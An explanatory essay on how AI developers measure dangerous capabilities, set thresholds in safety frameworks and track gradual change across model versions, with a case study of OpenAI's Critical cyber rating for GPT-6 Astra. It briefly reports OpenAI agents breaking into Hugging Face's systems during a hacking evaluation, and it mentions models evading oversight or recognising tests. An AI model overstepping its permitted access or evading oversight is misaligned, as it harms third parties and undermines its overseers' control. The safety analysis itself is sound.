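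Whether the test is worth its cost depends on the harm and on what the developer would do with the result. In the earlier example, the new version causes 90 extra failures a day. A $3,000 test that led to a fix would pay for itself in about a month if each failure wasted a dollar of somebody's time, and in about five minutes if each destroyed data worth $10,000. If people will use a model only 1,000 times in total, a failure rate of one in 100,000 gives a 1% chance of any failure, and measuring the rate more precisely is seldom worthwhile unless a failure would be catastrophic.

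When even one failure would be too many, testing the model directly can't provide enough assurance, because it would take more trials than the model will have uses. A separate safeguard that blocks failures is easier to test. If a developer deliberately provokes 300 failures and the safeguard stops them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate, which would cut the rate of harmful failures at least a hundredfold. This bound applies only if the provoked failures resemble those in real use, which is hard to check for a failure nobody has seen yet.

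## Capability levels and safety thresholds

Safeguards take money and computing power, and they sometimes block legitimate work, so developers need a rule for which models get them. Most leading developers publish such a rule in a safety framework, which defines a few levels of dangerous capability and lists the safeguards required at each. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

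### From test results to a level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat. High models need safeguards against misuse before release, and Critical models also need safeguards during development.

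OpenAI starts with automated tests to judge which capability level a model has reached. Most have an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a given level. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can add slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

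In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports four tests for the High level in biology. In the last column, refusals count as successes, because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
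| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four adjusted scores are above their thresholds, but only two of the unadjusted ones are. The difference comes from the test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and gave a refusal or a deliberately incomplete answer to another 16. The threshold is 48, so Astra's score is ten below it, or six above it if those 16 count as correct.

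The thresholds are estimates too. The 36.4% is the 80th percentile of scores from only 12 experts, so it is roughly the third-best score, and including a different expert could have changed it. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests are saturated. The advisory group can allow for such weaknesses because the framework calls for an overall judgement, but the resulting label, "High", does not show them.

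### A threshold is a rule for acting

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when to act, but a threshold's wording can leave it unclear whether a model has reached it, even if the measurement is exact. Rounding 80.6% to 81%, by contrast, follows an exact rule, and anyone with the unrounded score can check it.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. If an evaluator knew that a model could break into exactly 12 of 100 hardened systems, no further test would settle whether 12 is "many". OpenAI could write "at least 10 of the systems on this list" instead, but the rating would then depend on which systems were listed and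 might miss a model that was better at attacking others.

The wording is also only loosely tied to an amount of harm. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It has three tiers of hacking ability, and the top tier's description is almost identical to that of the Critical level in the older framework. But the new framework is meant to prevent single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the older framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

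Errors also matter differently at a threshold. Rounding up and rounding down by the same amount are usually about equally bad, but leaving a dangerous model unprotected may be much worse than protecting a harmless one. Let p be the probability that a model has reached the level, L the expected harm if it has and the safeguards are missing, and C the cost of the safeguards. Waiting has an expected cost of pL, so the developer should act when

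p > C/L.

If the harm would be 20 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should act as soon as the probability that a model is past the threshold exceeds 5%. This is the reasoning behind a precautionary rule. In its newer framework, OpenAI describes treating models as past a threshold when the company could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. But "cannot rule out" is vague, since it could describe a probability of 2% or 40%.

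### Google's and Anthropic's levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets Critical Capability Levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the cybersecurity level if it can provide enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This definition is more direct about the harm than OpenAI's, but less specific about which skills an evaluator should test.

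Google sets an alert threshold below each Critical level, to give warning that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the Critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually consists mainly of safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the Critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold.

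The April 2026 version of the framework added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less than severe risks. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. Google has not set one for hacking. When a model reaches a Tracked or Critical level, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. Before releasing a model at a Critical level, it must also review a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

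Google and OpenAI use "Critical" for different levels of capability. Google's Critical level for weapons covers models that could help people with low or medium resources. It resembles OpenAI's High level, at which a model could help a novice make a known weapon. At OpenAI's Critical level, a model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or carry out the whole process itself.

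Anthropic's original framework paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 the company introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, but left the higher levels largely undefined. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the framework, Anthropic (2026) reported that its preset levels had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

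Anthropic gives biology as an example of what it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing a written test doesn't show that a model could guide somebody through the laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Adding questions to the written tests would not show whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

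When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. This protected its own models, but the uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and competitors to act. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would create agreement about the risks, but it concluded that this mostly hadn't happened.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from the company's models every three to six months. For AI research capabilities, Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic replaced two thresholds with one. The lower of the old thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024,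 into one year. Google was adding lower levels at about the same time.

### The classification of GPT-6 Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rating, so the label did not show how much hacking ability had risen within the level. The two older tests that OpenAI had used to assess High capability were little more informative, because models had saturated them and OpenAI had retired them. Newer benchmarks in the GPT-5.6 Sol system card gave more detail than the label.

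Before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its leading models and on its main training runs, and did not cover every run that used tools. Models below the Critical threshold were evidently capable enough to cause harm in a less closely monitored part of the company.

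On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and promised tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

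OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gives an idea of the delays and extra computing involved. The company had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered, and many tasks involving Astra had not yet resumed.

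OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with tighter limits on the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

Much of the evidence for the rating came from long trials in which experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a web browser's protections, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

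These results are impressive, but one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems. The outside evidence in the system card was mixed. The security company Irregular found serious unknown flaws with Astra's help, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The AI Security Institute's later results on the undefended Zero Energy network somewhat support the rating under the other condition. The Critical rating seems reasonable, but it required a judgement that could not be made from the benchmark scores.

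The precautionary rule brought stricter safeguards into force 25 days before the final rating. OpenAI links the monitoring of all Astra's work with tools directly to the August 7 finding, but it introduced some other measures that month in response to the Hugging Face incident. The final rating agreed with the warning, though one case is not enough to estimate how often such warnings would be false alarms.

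The rule gave OpenAI little time to prepare, because Astra may already have passed the Critical threshold by the time of the warning. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on August 18 it was still promising a revision. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new requirements. Whether this met the framework's requirement depends on whether the new requirements counted as suitable safeguards and whether the obligation to halt applied before the final rating.

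### Few levels or many

Having few levels makes it easier for a company to commit in advance. Each level needs its own tests, safeguards and staff, and a company could hardly prepare a separate plan for every possible score. Anthropic says its framework made safeguards a condition for launching models, which pushed the company to build better filters for questions about weapons.

Duties tied to a level are also easier for outsiders to check. If a company declares a model High, a journalist or regulator can ask whether the company introduced the safeguards it promised for that level. They would find it much harder to check whether a company had strengthened its safeguards "in proportion" to a rise from 55% to 63% on a virology test. Levels can also give companies and governments a common reference point, though the different meanings of "Critical" limit this benefit.

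The main disadvantage is that an increase within a level triggers no action, as with the wide moderate level in the first example. Adding levels would help only if they changed what people did. OpenAI's first framework also had low and medium levels, but the company removed them in 2025 because they played no part in running the framework.

A developer also has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers demanding requirements. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, report that Anthropic gave this as one of its justifications for changing its framework. Under the old version, declaring a higher level could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The incentive to avoid declaring one could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk.

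The incentive can affect an honest developer. Suppose that the safeguards cost $50 million and that a dangerous model without them would do $1 billion of expected harm, of which $100 million would fall on the developer. The developer should add the safeguards once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 5% (50/1,000) if it counts all the harm, but it would wait until the probability exceeds 50% (50/100) if it counts only its own losses. At a probability of 30%, it could sincerely call the evidence inconclusive and ask for another study.

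A developer whose model is near a threshold also makes many small choices that could decide the result, such as how to count refusals on the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI chose the more cautious way to count them, and it declared Astra Critical despite the drawbacks. Anthropic likewise applied stricter safeguards when it was unsure. These examples show that the incentive doesn't always determine the outcome, but they are little help in estimating how often it does, because outsiders rarely hear about a level that a company considered declaring and didn't.

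Making a threshold less burdensome to cross weakens the incentive to avoid crossing it, but can also weaken the protection it provides. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the implied commitment to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. On balance, they would still rather a company be open about what it will do than make a promise it won't keep, and they think the Risk Reports partly make up for the lost commitment. Those reports still depend largely on Anthropic's assessment of itself, because the new policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances.

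### Training compute as a legal line

Laws often use a much more exact threshold, the number of calculations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to have the capabilities that bring extra duties. California's 2025 law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ calculations to train on 16 trillion tokens and 1.02 × 10²⁵ to train on 17 trillion, which puts it over the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The two versions would probably be almost equally capable, but the Act would presume that only the second has high-impact capabilities.

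This line avoids most of the "zone of ambiguity". A developer can calculate its position before training starts, and a model can't change the result by refusing to answer or recognising a test. But compute is only a proxy for the quantity that matters. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a model at the European line with 1.25 × 10²⁴ calculations, an eighth as many. More and more dangerous models would fall below the line, even though it would be as exact as before. Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses while it works, which McFadyen and colleagues found can greatly improve its results.

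A compute threshold therefore works better for deciding which models need testing than for deciding which safeguards they need. California and the EU use compute thresholds in roughly this way, to help determine which developers must assess and manage serious risks. The developers' frameworks then describe the capabilities and safeguards in more detail. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, unlike its framework for legal duties, does not depend on compute thresholds.

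### Warnings before the line

Google's Tracked levels are one way to respond to capability increases below a Critical level. They apply some duties earlier without requiring everything that a Critical level does. Because the duties are lighter, a developer also has less reason to avoid declaring that a model has reached the level. But each new level adds another boundary with its own wording, and a model can still improve unnoticed between the Tracked and Critical levels.

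A safety margin deals more directly with growth and measurement error. Suppose the developer from the first example needs stronger safeguards at a score of 90%. Its models improve by 1 point a month, it tests them every three months, and the safeguards take three months to build. It therefore needs six months' warning, so it should act when a model's true score is 84%.

A model with a true score of 84% may score lower by chance on a test of 500 tasks, where the standard error is about 1.6 points. For a 95% chance of triggering an alert, the alert threshold must be 1.645 standard errors below 84%, or about 81.3%. Versions A and B, at 80.6% and 81.2%, would not trigger an alert, but version C, at 81.8%, would, although all three are moderate risks. If progress doubled to 2 points a month, the alert threshold would have to fall to about 75%.

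Google tests more often or adjusts its alert thresholds when progress speeds up. Even so, if the margin between an alert threshold and the dangerous capability level is based on past progress, it can be too small for a sudden jump. A wide margin causes more false alarms, and people may stop taking them seriously if the usual response is to move the alert threshold.

Publishing how far a model is from the next threshold lets outsiders see progress that its capability level hides. OpenAI already does this to some extent for biology, where it rates Astra below the Critical level. In this table from OpenAI's results, higher scores are better, but each test uses a different scale.

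| Test for the Critical level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether virus shells assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting whether coronaviruses enter cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Astra closed a third of the remaining distance on the protein test and almost none on the other two. Two more improvements of the same size would bring a model to the protein threshold. However, the thresholds on the protein and coronavirus tests are preliminary, informed by internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. A model could also reach all the thresholds without being able to design a dangerous virus, because the tests measure only related skills.

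For hacking, OpenAI based the Critical rating on its combined evidence instead of a numerical cutoff, so it had no comparable distance to the threshold to publish. It could still have reported how many hardened systems of each kind its models had broken into, how much human help each break-in needed, and how many hours it took. Those figures would have let readers track progress toward "many" systems without first agreeing on what "many" meant.

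Developers can also make less depend on a threshold by requiring some safeguards for every leading model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes structured safety documentation before reinforcement learning continues on any leading model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research to public release. When a requirement applies to every training run, a developer gains less by keeping a model just below a threshold.

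## Small changes that add up across model versions

A developer can compare each new version of a model with the one before, detect no difference each time, and still end up with a much more capable or much less safe model. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes an example of the same problem from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. In it, a drinker prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, numbered from 0 to 400. Cup 0 contains one cube's worth of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the last, so cup 400 contains five. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but prefers cup 0 to cup 400.

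Theories of preference had generally assumed that someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, would also be indifferent between A and C. Applying that assumption repeatedly along the row would make cups 0 and 400 equally good. Luce (1956) dropped the assumption in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* and worked out a theory in which people notice only differences above a certain size.

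### Semiorders

In its simplest form, the theory gives each option x a number u(x), which represents how much the person likes it. The person prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ,

where δ is the just noticeable difference. If neither number exceeds the other by more than δ, the person is indifferent. Preferences of this kind form a semiorder. Suzuki sets out three conditions that define one:

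- The person never prefers an option to itself.
- If the person prefers w to x and y to z, they also prefer w to z or y to x.
- If the person prefers w to x and x to y, then for any fourth option z, they prefer w to z or z to y.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, for a finite set of options, preferences meet these conditions exactly when suitable numbers u(x) exist.

Tests of statistical significance can hide gradual change in much the same way. If each version attempts its own set of 500 tasks and succeeds about 80% of the time, two scores must differ by about 5 points to be significantly different. If three successive versions score 78%, 81% and 84%, neither 3-point gap is significant, but the 6-point gap between the first and third is. Finding no significant difference between consecutive versions therefore doesn't rule out a significant difference between versions further apart.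 However, if each version is significantly better than the one before, it is also significantly better than all earlier versions.

The third condition can fail if some tests are much less precise than others. Suppose three versions score 80%, 82% and 84% with standard errors of 0.5 points, so each is significantly better than the one before. A fourth version solves 25 of 30 items, or 83%, with a standard error of about 7 points. This version isn't significantly different from any of the others, so no single value of δ can describe all four results.

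Comparing each of two similar options with a more distant third can reveal a difference between them. Suppose the coffee drinker can only distinguish cups that are at least 50 apart. Cups 0 and 1 taste the same, yet the drinker can tell cup 50 from cup 0 but not from cup 1. Real tasters and tests have no such sharp limit, so the method requires repeated comparisons. It is still one reason to keep an old version of a model as a reference.

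### The self-torturer

*The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) quotes a case described by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week they can stay at the current setting or go up by one, but they can never go back. Each advance earns them $10,000 and seems to add no pain, because neighbouring settings feel the same. At setting 1,000 they have $10 million and are in so much pain that they would return all the money to switch the device off.

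The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the result as a preference loop. The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. A semiorder can't contain such a loop. Luce's coffee drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups, whereas the self-torturer prefers the higher of two neighbouring settings because of the money. A developer is in a similar position if each release brings revenue and useful features but adds a risk too small to measure.

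Both cases look like the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but repeating the step turns 10,000 grains into five, which are not a heap. Counting the grains exactly doesn't settle where "heap" begins. The coffee drinker, however, just can't measure sugar accurately by taste, and a laboratory scale would solve that. OpenAI's threshold of breaking into "many" hardened systems is vague in the same way as "heap". More test items wouldn't fix that, but they would help with a 0.3-point decline in safety that disappears in random variation, because that is a measurement problem like the coffee drinker's.

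Philosophers disagree about whether the self-torturer is a separate problem or a version of the paradox of the heap. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by Tenenbaum and Raffman, treats it as separate because the self-torturer decides each week whether a small increase in pain is worth $10,000, rather than looking for the point where pain becomes unbearable. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that this comparison can have a vague boundary too. At some setting the next increase stops being worth the money, though it may be impossible to say which setting.

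Elson illustrates this with an artificially precise model, in which each advance adds 5 units of benefit and the total harm from pain is about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. Moving from setting 9 to 10 adds about 4.4 units of harm, and moving from 10 to 11 adds about 5.9, so the person should stop at 10. By setting 16 they are worse off than when they started. If the real case has the same shape, the self-torturer doesn't always have good reason to advance, even though every step looks alike.

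Better measurement might show the self-torturer where to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in which the self-torturer tries the settings many times and describes the pain each time. Neighbouring settings might then differ slightly, with "moderately painful" making up 3.7% of the descriptions at one and 4% at the next. The self-torturer would need about 64,000 trials at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

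If a model's failure rate rises from 3.7% to 4%, users experience three more failures in every thousand uses, whether or not a test detects the rise. So for AI safety, there is little force in Tenenbaum and Raffman's objection that the self-torturer may care only about how the pain feels now, and not about how often they would describe it differently.

Their other, more relevant objection is that for some risks, even perfect measurement doesn't identify a stopping point. Suppose each cigarette has the same tiny, independent chance of starting a cancer. The smoker faces the same choice every time, so if the first cigarette is worth the risk, the thousandth seems to be worth it too. Similarly, if every release of a model carried an independent 1% chance of a disaster, 50 releases would carry a 39% chance, but the fiftieth would be no riskier than the first, so there would be no more reason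 to cancel it.

An obvious remedy is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. White agrees that this is useful advice but thinks it doesn't fully explain why going too far is irrational, since someone who went all the way to 1,000 without ever making a plan would break no plan but still act irrationally. White instead judges each choice by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start. On that view, outsiders can fairly criticise a developer for a long series of small increases in risk, even if the developer never promised to limit the total.

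### Ten versions of one model

Changes that are each too small to detect can add up to a detectable one. Suppose a developer releases ten versions of a model, each truly 1 point better than the last, and every score has an independent standard error of 1.8 points, as with single runs on separate sets of 500 tasks. The difference between any two scores then has a standard error of √2 × 1.8, or 2.55 points. The 1-point gap between neighbouring versions is only 0.4 standard errors, while the 9-point gap between the first and last is 3.5 standard errors.

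A fitted trend also uses the eight scores in between. The developer numbers the versions from 1 to n and finds the straight line that best fits the scores. If each score has a standard error of s, the standard error of the line's slope is

SE(slope) = s × √(12/(n(n² − 1))).

With ten versions and s at 1.8 points, the standard error of the slope is about 0.2 points per version, so the true slope of 1 point per version is about five standard errors from zero.

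| Comparison | True change | Standard error | Change in standard errors | Chance of significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring versions | 1 point | 2.55 points | 0.4 | 7% |
| First and last | 9 points | 2.55 points | 3.5 | 94% |
| Fitted trend | 1 point per version | 0.20 points per version | 5.0 | 99.9% |

On average, fewer than one of the nine comparisons between consecutive versions would be significant, so a developer who looked only at those would probably conclude that little was changing. The trend across all versions has an 80% chance of being significant by the seventh version, while a comparison of only the first and latest versions doesn't reach that chance until the ninth.

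Rounding the scores to whole percentages would barely obscure the trend, but publishing only a risk level would hide it completely if all ten versions were rated moderate risk.

A significant slope doesn't show that every version improved. If the first nine versions were identical and the tenth was 9 points better, the expected slope would be about 0.5 points per version, or 2.5 standard errors from zero. The developer should plot the individual scores as well as fitting the line.

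### Correlated errors

The calculation assumes that the errors in different versions' scores are independent. But developers often give every version the same tasks, and errors that all the versions share then cancel out in the differences between scores, as in a paired comparison.

Suppose half of the variance in each score comes from an error that all ten versions share. The standard error that matters for comparisons falls from 1.8 to 1.27 points. The first and last versions are then 5.0 standard errors apart instead of 3.5, and the slope is 7.1 standard errors from zero instead of 5.0.

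Errors that only neighbouring versions share make a trend harder to detect. Suppose the developer tests two versions each month, and the computers used that month affect both scores equally. If this accounts for all the random error, comparisons within a month are exact, but the ten scores contain only five independent errors. The slope is then only 3.6 standard errors from zero. A developer who used the ordinary formula would still calculate 5.0 and be too confident in the trend.

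A lasting change to the test can look like a trend in the model. Suppose the model never improves, but new marking software adds 3 points to the scores of versions 6 to 10. The expected slope is 0.45 points per version, or 2.3 standard errors from zero by the ordinary formula. The developer would find a significant improvement about 63% of the time. Rerunning version 5 with the new software would help to reveal the mistake, which is another reason to keep old versions.

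### The previous version or a fixed baseline

A full safety assessment takes a lot of work, so developers need a rule for when a new version has changed enough to require one. Suppose a developer reassesses its model whenever the score has risen by at least 5 points. The developer could measure the rise from the previous version or from a fixed baseline, such as version 1.

If scores were exact and each version improved by 1 point, comparisons with the previous version would never reach the 5-point limit that triggers a reassessment, however much the model had improved in total. Comparisons with version 1 would reach it at version 6. If each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, a comparison with the previous version has about a 6% chance of reaching the limit at every step. A comparison with version 1 has a 50% chance at version 6 and a 94% chance at version 10.

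Any error in a fixed baseline's score affects all later comparisons. If version 1 scored 2 points too high, the chance of triggering a reassessment at version 6 would fall from 50% to 13%. The developer should measure the baseline more precisely than the other versions, and may eventually need a new one, since a test that suited the first version could be far too easy for the twentieth.

Google compares new versions of a model with the last version it fully assessed against the capability levels in its safety framework. It normally does a full assessment before the first outside release of a new leading model. For later versions, it looks for meaningful new capabilities or "material increases in performance", using general benchmarks and facts about the model, such as its size. It may also run lighter versions of its safety tests.

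Under this rule, small improvements add up until the next full assessment. If Google treated 5 points as material, the developer in the example would reassess at version 6 and again at version 11, measuring the second change from version 6. Moving the baseline is reasonable because each full assessment compares the model with a fixed capability level instead of measuring only how much it has changed.

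But Google's framework doesn't define a material increase with a number. It also requires a reassessment only if the company believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. If Google wrongly judged the accumulated increase harmless, it could postpone a reassessment despite using the right baseline.

### Marginal risk

Developers also compare their models with those of other companies. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to the risk that already exists. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. Under its framework, the marginal risk of a Google release is probably low if similarly capable models are available with few safeguards.

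This approach is dangerous because the standard of comparison gets worse with every release. Suppose each new model from any company raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% compared with the most dangerous model already available. Each increase looks small, but after 30 releases the risk would be 4.3 times as high as at the start. The industry could gradually accept a level of risk that it would have rejected as a single step, just as a developer could if it compared each version only with its predecessor.

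Supporters can reply that marginal risk measures only what a release adds. If anyone can already download an equally helpful model, keeping a new one private doesn't take that help away from attackers, and it deprives other people of the benefits. Total risk is a poor guide to a single release, because most of it may come from models the developer doesn't control.

I find this reply convincing for one developer acting alone, but it has a gap when several developers rely on it. Suppose two equally capable models are available without safeguards, and attackers use them for ten successful attacks a year. If only one developer added safeguards, the attackers would switch to the other model and the number would stay at ten. If both did, it would fall to two. Each developer can correctly calculate that its own lack of safeguards adds no attacks, yet together they could prevent eight a year.

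Google recognises part of this problem in its framework, which says that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. The framework also lets Google accept security for a model's weights that matches or exceeds what other developers use for similar models. If every company judged its security this way, all of them could have weak security and still pass. Publishing the total risk added since a fixed date alongside the marginal risk of each release would make a gradual rise visible without attributing all of it to the latest model.

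### Time horizons

A long trend is hard to follow on a single benchmark, because models soon get nearly everything right. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, uses tasks of very different lengths and estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the underlying formula, which amounts to

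P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(log h − log t))).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success probability is one half.

On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of 719 minutes. A gain of about 6 percentage points in the overall score on these tasks doubles the time horizon. The rise from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, so it corresponds to a gain of only about 8 points.

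Converting scores to time horizons also magnifies errors. If a model's overall score were uncertain by 6 points either way, a 12-hour time horizon could be anywhere from 6 to 24 hours. The uncertainty is greatest for the most capable models. The choice of success rate matters too, since the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time rose by only about 40% from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

Better results can shorten a model's estimated time horizon. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes in the data lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. The extra passes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A small change in a time horizon may therefore come from the shape of the curve rather than the model's performance on long tasks.

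Task lengths also depend on whose work is timed. METR found that on tasks taken from its own software, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired. By the engineers' times, a 12-hour horizon on such tasks would be just over an hour. A constant factor like this doesn't affect the growth rate, but it affects any claim that a model can do a day's work. METR has also repeatedly warned that its tasks are tidier than most real work.

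### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a two-parameter item response theory model, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model's predicted score on a benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve as the probability of success on a single question.

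If the slope is 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so they are three units apart. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

In late 2025, the method covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The leading models were improving by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI has since rescaled the scores, moving GPT-5 from 2.7 to 150. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 75.

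Epoch AI also tested whether the index could give early warning of faster progress. In simulated data, it reliably detected a doubling of the rate of improvement within two to three months. But the simulation had a single, sudden change of pace, and a real acceleration might build up slowly. In real data, most models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks, and developers can train a model to do well on popular benchmarks without improving it as much elsewhere.

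### The dispute over units

On Epoch AI's index, progress looks like a fairly straight line, while time horizons curve sharply upwards. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the two graphs are essentially the same picture on different scales. Four imaginary models show how this can happen:

| Model | Overall score | Gain in points | Time horizon | Gain in hours |
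|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | | 1 hour | |
| B | 46% | 6 | 2 hours | 1 |
| C | 52% | 6 | 4 hours | 2 |
| D | 58% | 6 | 8 hours | 4 |

The same models, giving the same answers, show steady progress when measured in points and accelerating progress when measured in hours. To decide which description is right, we would need a unit of capability that represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, and according to the essay, no such unit exists. A higher score is usually good evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better.

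The index has the same problem, because the S-shaped curve determines the size of its units. On that curve, the step from 50% to 88% is twice as large as the step from 27% to 50%. On a straight line, it would be only 1.65 times as large. Epoch AI's researchers found that a straight line with cut-offs at the top and bottom fitted the data about as well as the curve. The choice makes little difference to the broad trend, but it can matter when comparing the sizes of two jumps.

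If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the 426-minute step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). This counts against using hours as the unit, though they look more natural because employers pay for work by the hour. The essay suggests that the curve may be steep because the time a person needs tends to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons.

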